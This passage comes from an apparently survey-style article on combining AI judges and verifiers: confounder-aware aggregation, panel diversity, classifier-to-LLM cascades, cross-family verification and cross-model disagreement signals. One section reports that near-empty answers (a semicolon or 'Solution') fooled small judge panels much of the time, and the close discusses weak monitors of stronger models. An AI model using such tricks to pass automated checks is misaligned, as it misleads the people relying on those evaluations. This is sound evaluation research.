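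In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model each judge's score as depending on the true quality of a response and on *confounders*, hidden features such as length that sway many judges at once. CARE-SVD splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into S − L. S has few non-zero entries, which show which pairs of judges are linked directly, and L represents the hidden factors that influence many judges. CARE-SVD treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. CARE-Tensor handles yes-or-no questions and preferences. It sorts the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses the way the groups' scores vary together to infer how judges typically score each combination of quality and confounder.

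The judges were 11 to 20 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so this is the most direct test of small judges. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six datasets of numerical scores, about 15% lower than simple averaging. The table gives accuracy in percent on the other six datasets. "Best alternative" is the most accurate of six other methods on that dataset.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best alternative | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
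|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better response | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP (preferred answers) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Preferred summaries | 60.0 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-SVD did worse than a plain majority vote on three of these datasets, while CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six and the best alternative on five. As with the pair model, the comparison covers only ways of combining votes and does not include the best single judge.

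CARE also made small judges harder to fool, but still not reliable. Zhao and colleagues submitted answers that contained only a semicolon or a stock phrase such as "Solution", and gave the judges the true answer for comparison. A majority vote accepted these empty answers 44 to 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor rejected two of the six kinds entirely but accepted the other four 37 to 50% of the time.

CARE-SVD's weak point is the step that decides which hidden factor is quality. If nearly all judges reward length more consistently than quality, the method will treat length as quality and make the shared bias worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a few examples that people have rated.

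Kohli did not test CARE but argues that it faces the same limit as the simpler methods, because pairs of judges from the same family are hardly more correlated than other pairs. This objection would apply to a method that corrects only for families, but CARE also models factors that all judges share. Testing CARE on Kohli's votes, with the best single judge included, would give stronger evidence on this question than either paper does.

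### Choosing judges that differ

A team can also change who sits on the panel. Li and colleagues formed every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, for three inference datasets and a set of online comments. In all eight cases, some panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two of that panel's members was enough to raise accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. A second search, which put variety first, replaced judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd, and panel accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

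So the most accurate judges were partly redundant, and a weaker judge with different errors could add more than another strong one. But Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same 1,000 items. They compared thousands of panels in each case, so some would have looked better by luck, and gains of a point or two may shrink on new items. Estimating the correlations takes less data than searching for the best panel. In Kohli's data, the number of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 labelled items.

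## Passing a verdict to a second, different model

A panel runs every judge on every case, while a cascade runs a second judge only when the first has low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cascade in which the decision model Jev passes a case to a stronger judge when its confidence is below a threshold. The stronger judge decides the case without access to Jev's verdict. Developers can also give the second judge the first verdict, which provides more information but makes its errors depend on the first judge's. Or they can run both judges on every case and average their probabilities, but this loses the saving from running the second judge only on some cases.

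### What a cascade can gain

To see when a cascade is more accurate than its second judge alone, we can split the cases into those the first judge keeps and those it passes on. On the cases it passes on, the cascade gives the second judge's verdict, so the two options can't differ there. On the kept cases, the cascade wins where only the first judge is right and loses where only the second is. As shares of all cases,

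gain over the second judge = (kept, only the first judge right) − (kept, only the second judge right)

Rao and Callison-Burch write the same quantity as s(a₁ − a₂), where s is the share of cases kept and a₁ and a₂ are the two judges' accuracies on those cases. The second judge's lead on the other cases doesn't appear in the formula because a team that used only the second judge would have it too.

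Suppose the first judge keeps 600 of 1,000 cases, and the second judge is right on 800 of the 1,000. The table shows how many correct verdicts each option gives when the two judges' errors are unrelated and when both judges find the same cases hard.

| | Right on 600 kept cases | Right on 400 passed on | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 540 | 220 | 760 |
| Second judge, unrelated errors | 480 | 320 | 800 |
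| Cascade, unrelated errors | 540 | 320 | 860 |
| Second judge, shared errors | 535 | 265 | 800 |
| Cascade, shared errors | 540 | 265 | 805 |

If the two judges' errors are unrelated, only the first judge is right on 108 of the kept cases and only the second on 48, so the cascade gets 60 more verdicts right than the second judge alone, a gain of 6 points. If they share errors, the two counts might be 15 and 10, for a gain of half a point. A judge tends to be confident about easy cases, and if the second judge finds the same cases easy, the first will rarely be right where the second is wrong. The overlap does lower the cost, since the cascade matches the second judge while using it on only 40% of the cases.

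A cascade uses the first judge's verdict on every case that judge keeps, so any gain over the first judge alone comes from the cases passed on. The cascade is therefore more accurate than either judge alone only if the first judge is more accurate on the kept cases and the second is more accurate on the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that a first judge close to guessing passes on 90 to 100% of cases, however well its confidence matches its accuracy, so the cascade saves few or no calls to the second judge.

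### Two classifiers and nine panels

Rao and Callison-Burch tested these conditions on the 5,003 judgments from the price comparison in the introduction. They compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open model with 27 billion parameters that, like Jev, returns only probabilities, with the same cheap language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The language models judged one criterion at a time in the main runs and a whole rubric at once in others. Across both set-ups, the language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev and 18 to 357 times as much as the Decider. They took 28 to 350 times as long as Jev and 5 to 67 times as long as the Decider, whose speed depended mostly on Perplexity's limit on requests.

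The judgments fall into nine panels, each with human labels. In two panels, the task is to decide whether a chemistry answer or a chatbot's health advice meets a criterion. In the other seven, it is mostly to choose a level on a scale for texts such as learners' essays, dialogues and assistant replies. Each classifier had 27 comparisons, one with each of three language models on each panel. Jev was significantly more accurate than the language model in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. The Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. The classifiers can therefore often replace a cheap language model, though many of the comparisons were inconclusive.

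To see whether the classifiers and the language models make the same errors, Rao and Callison-Burch took each classifier's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven scale panels. For each classifier, that gave 84 errors and 252 verdicts from the three language models. Of these verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer and 86.5% repeated the Decider's. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%. These expected rates are high because they reflect how often each language model gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and label.

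The language models repeated 58 to 68% of all of Jev's errors, depending on the panel, but 80 to 93% of the errors in its highest confidence band. A cascade keeps the verdicts in this band rather than passing them to a second model.

Some of the repeated errors may only reflect disputed labels, as with Kohli's nine judges. On the six scale panels with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The health panel is a better test, because the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there. The language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected under independence. They repeated the Decider's answer in 16 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 9 expected, and the labels for all 12 of its errors were unanimous. So the shared errors are real, but the Decider's 86.5% probably overstates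 how often they occur when the label is undisputed.

Shared instructions may explain part of the overlap. Human raters placed 36% of the essay judgments in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each placed at most about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the criteria do not state, such as comparing an essay with those of other learners. If so, a second judge given the same criteria would make the same mistake, and clearer criteria would help more than another model. The Decider's results complicate this explanation. It was given the same criteria but matched the labels on 51.0% of the essay judgments, almost as often as one human rater matched the other (51.4%). It may have learned how people rate from its training data, which include more than half a million examples from public collections.

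### What the cascades gained

Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to calculate how cascades would have performed. For each panel, they tried every language model as the second judge with a range of thresholds, and reported the best combination. They chose the threshold on the same cases they used to measure the result, which makes the gains look larger than they would be in use. The table shows the best cascade with Jev as the first judge. The last column compares it with the most accurate single judge, which may be Jev itself, asked in a different format.

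| Panel | Judgments kept | Only Jev right | Only second judge right | Gain over second judge (points) | Gain over best single judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 720 of 819 | 63 | 26 | +4.5 | −0.4 |
| Health advice | 270 of 406 | 18 | 10 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Learners' essays | 2 of 1,548 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dialogue turns | 306 of 600 | 10 | 8 | +0.3 | −5.2 |
| Whole dialogues | 1 of 233 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
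| Assistant replies | 193 of 352 | 14 | 12 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Long answers to questions | 171 of 358 | 2 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Replies about a topic | 147 of 360 | 2 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Replies in character | 214 of 299 | 10 | 6 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

On the kept cases, Jev had a significant lead only for chemistry answers. Even there, the cascade scored slightly below Jev alone, because the second judge, Gemini, was weaker than Jev on that panel. On the essays, Jev was wrong about 87% of the time whether it was confident or not. Its confidence therefore didn't help identify which verdicts to keep, and the best threshold sent almost everything to Gemini.

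Jev did pass on the right kind of case among the assistant replies. Of the replies it passed to Gemini, Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 36, while Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 14. That lead makes the cascade more accurate than Jev alone, but as the formula shows, it can't make the cascade more accurate than Gemini alone.

The largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points, on the health panel, with the language models reasoning at high effort. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half, the largest gain in any run with the cheaper language models was 2.5 points.

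Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, but for a different reason. They beat their second judges by 17.4 points on the essays and 8.9 on the assistant replies, so the Decider was often right where the language models were wrong. But the Decider was also the best single judge on six of the nine panels, in one format or another, which left a second judge little to add. Its lead on the assistant replies may come partly from its training data, which include labels from the same collection as those replies.

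The cascades did well at saving money. A cascade tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model on seven panels with Jev first, and on six with the Decider first. On six of Jev's seven panels, the cascade cost 16 to 48% as much as the model and lost between 0.2 and 1.8 points on cases not used to choose the threshold. When the language models judged whole rubrics at once, which is cheaper, the cascades cost less than half as much on only four panels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports a similar tradeoff for another cascade with a Jev-style first judge, which cut costs by 70 to 80% and lost under 2% in accuracy.

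### Stronger second judges

A more capable second judge might avoid the mistakes that the cheap ones share with Jev, so Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the test with a more expensive model from each vendor: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. The best cascade beat the best single judge of either tier by 1.7 points with Jev first and by 1.4 points with the Decider first.

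This is a weak test of capability, because the costlier models were hardly better judges. Over all panels, Terra was right on 52.2% of judgments and Luna on 50.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 55.4%, was less accurate than the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 57.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro are older than their cheaper counterparts. The results show that paying more for a model doesn't get you different errors, but they leave open how a much more accurate model would affect the cascade. Such a model would make the cascade more accurate, but the cascade would be less likely to beat that model used alone, which would also be right on more of the cases that the first judge keeps.

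The results also don't rule out that a judge's design affects its errors. The Decider was developed from a Qwen language model, and some of its training examples were labeled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as Luna and Terra. Jev's training data are undisclosed. The classifiers may resemble language models because they learned from the same text, or from language models themselves.

### Verifiers from the same family and from others

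A developer who can't inspect the training data can at least choose a checker from another model family. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how models check their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku, general knowledge and graduate-level science. The checker, or verifier, saw the question and the answer, reasoned, and marked the answer correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer.

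They measure a verifier's value by its *gain*:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If the verifier shares more of the model's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 69% of the accepted answers are right and the gain drops to 9 points.

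Lu and colleagues present the gain as the improvement from having the model answer repeatedly until the verifier accepts. That holds only if the questions are about equally hard. Suppose the model is always right on half of the questions and right only 1% of the time on the other half, while the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model answers each question once, 90% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of about 40 points. But if it repeats each question until the verifier accepts an answer, it ends up with wrong answers to most of the hard questions, and its accuracy rises only from 50.5% to 54%. The gain is therefore a better measure for users who discard rejected answers than for those who replace them. In the researchers' own test of 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, the gain did predict which pairs improved most.

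Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families, mainly because verifiers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family. Larger verifiers were more accurate overall and rejected fewer right answers, but they did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones, and within some families they accepted more. For Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, the strongest reasoners in the group, self-checking brought almost no gain, while checking models from other families brought the most.

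Training for reasoning widened this difference. It raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 models by 35 points on average and made them better at verifying answers from other model families, but it reduced the gain from checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen 3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. If so, a second check by the same model would repeat one the answer had already passed.

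The comparison is biased towards cross-family checking. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from any verifier, and strong verifiers tend to belong to families of strong models. A Qwen 3 model has more wrong answers to remove when it checks Llama models than when it checks other Qwen 3 models. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking therefore comes from checking weaker models. Verifiers also accept wrong answers more often when they come from models in the same family. This is better evidence of shared errors, though a strong model's few mistakes may be harder for any verifier to spot.

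But another feature of the design probably makes the benefit of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its trained version as different families, and the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested are versions of Qwen. Many of their cross-family pairs therefore share most of their pretraining.

They also measured similarity directly, by comparing the meaning of two models' solutions. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. When the models came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. When they came from the same family, there was no clear relation, and by an alternative measure the gain rose slightly. A team with several sufficiently accurate candidates from other developers might therefore prefer the one whose solutions are least similar to the main model's.

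The gain also varied with the type of problem. It was largest for mathematics and logic and smallest for factual questions, where choosing a different model family helps only if that family has information the first one lacks.

### A second reviewer for the same document

In these experiments, the verifier gives one verdict per answer, but a model reviewing a document or a program can find some faults and miss others. A team that can run two reviews therefore has to decide which model should do the second. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Each text contained five planted errors, 150 in all, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a total of 900 reviews, and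 a program checked whether the comments in each review matched the planted errors.

One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, or 56.7%. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 22.

This doesn't show that the benefit came from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. It found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison paired the best run with one of the weaker ones. A fairer comparison is with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts where both runs worked, they found 76 of 145 errors, while the mixed pair found 82. That difference of 4 percentage points could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −2 to +10.

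The two reviewers still tended to miss the same errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 both found 35 of the errors and both missed 65. Between them they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. These counts give a φ of about 0.31 between their misses, which is within the range for other pairs of different models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the small model in the test, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's text. Its F1 was 24.0% when it was given the original request along with the text and 27.0% when it was given only the text. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the text. Flash found only 20 to 24% of the errors per review, but 34 to 35% of its comments matched a planted error, the highest share of any reviewer. Its findings also overlapped least with Claude's. Flash seems to have flagged errors conservatively,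 finding different ones but too few. F1 for a single review doesn't measure what that review adds to another one, so Flash might still be worth its low price alongside another reviewer.

A different model also raises different false alarms. Song attributed 9% of the other models' unmatched comments to gaps in those models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a tool or feature Claude had mentioned did not exist. The kind of text also seemed to matter, since Claude scored best on the code but every other model beat it on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

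The records of the 360 reviews in which Claude checked its own work are weak, because only summaries that a Claude session wrote into files survive. Song excluded one run of 30 reviews because 92% of its comments appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and describes the rest as unverified. The matching program could credit a comment that only named the right line. It also looked for Korean keywords, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, which may have made Claude look worse than it was. Song is the only author, nobody checked the matches by hand, and Claude planted the errors. The result justifies repeating the experiment, with the order of the reviewers' abilities controlled, more than changing how a team reviews code.

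### Disagreement as a warning

All these methods ask the second model for a verdict. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) instead has the second model read the question and the first model's answer, and records the probability it gives to each word of that answer. If the first model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a model that has learned the correct year will give "1942" a low probability. The method needs no labelled examples or training, and it takes little compute because the second model doesn't generate any text.

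The main measure is the second model's *perplexity*. For an answer of T tokens, to which it gives the probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T)/T)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a perplexity of about 1.2. If the second token's probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity is about 10.5. Entropy is an alternative that measures how spread out the second model's probabilities are at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose.

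A model's own uncertainty can't reveal its confident errors, but a second model can help detect them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the second model's perplexity predicted the first model's errors with an average AUC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own entropy. The table compares several signals for pairs that differ in accuracy by more than five points. The models answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA with and without a supporting text.

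| Signal (AUC) | MMLU | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model asked whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model answers too, and the answers differ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First model answers ten times, and the meanings vary | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

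The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and asking them for a one-word verdict was nearly useless. Their probabilities were more informative. This fits what Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect, that small models can tell good answers from bad ones better than their written verdicts show. On mathematics, though, letting the second model solve the problem and comparing the results worked far better.

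The signal can also decide which questions to send to the second model, as in a cascade. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this recovers, averaged over every possible share of questions sent. On MMLU, the second model's perplexity recovered 0.80 of the gap and the first model's entropy recovered 0.55. By their formula, sending questions at random recovers half of the gap on average, although they describe the random result as zero. So the first model's entropy was hardly better than chance on this set.

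Disagreement reveals an error only if the second model doesn't share it. Gorbett and Jana had OLMo-7B answer MMLU questions and Llama-3-8B read the answers, then grouped the questions by which models were right. When only OLMo was wrong, Llama's perplexity averaged nine times its level on the other questions, which include those that both models got wrong. OLMo's own entropy was about the same in every group.

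When both models have learned the same falsehood, the second accepts the first's wrong answer as it would a right one. In the introduction's first example, with error rates of 10% and a φ of 0.4, the second model also fails on 46% of the first model's errors. If the two then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, about 28% of the first model's errors produce no disagreement, and a team that treats agreement as a sign of correctness would trust those answers.

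In one pair, the signal did worse than chance. When Qwen2.5-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with supporting text, its perplexity had an AUC of 0.42, so it tended to be slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana think the two models, whose accuracies differed by one point, had similar gaps in their knowledge. But similar accuracy doesn't imply shared gaps, and Mistral's perplexity on its own answers, which doesn't involve Qwen, had an AUC of only 0.30. This points to a different cause. Perhaps Mistral phrased its right answers in unusual ways, which raises perplexity even when the content is correct.

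How capable the second model must be seems to depend on the task. On MMLU, the accuracy gap between the two models had no clear relation to signal strength. The best result, an AUC of 0.90, came from running Qwen2.5-7B on the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer. On TriviaQA, a more accurate second model gave a clearly better signal, probably because it stored facts that the first model lacked.

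Gorbett and Jana tested only second models that were at least as accurate as the first. A small monitor of a large model is less accurate than the model it checks, so a disagreement more often means that the monitor is wrong. In the earlier example, a judge with 70% accuracy marked a model with 80% accuracy against the judge's own answers, and more than half of the answers it flagged were right.
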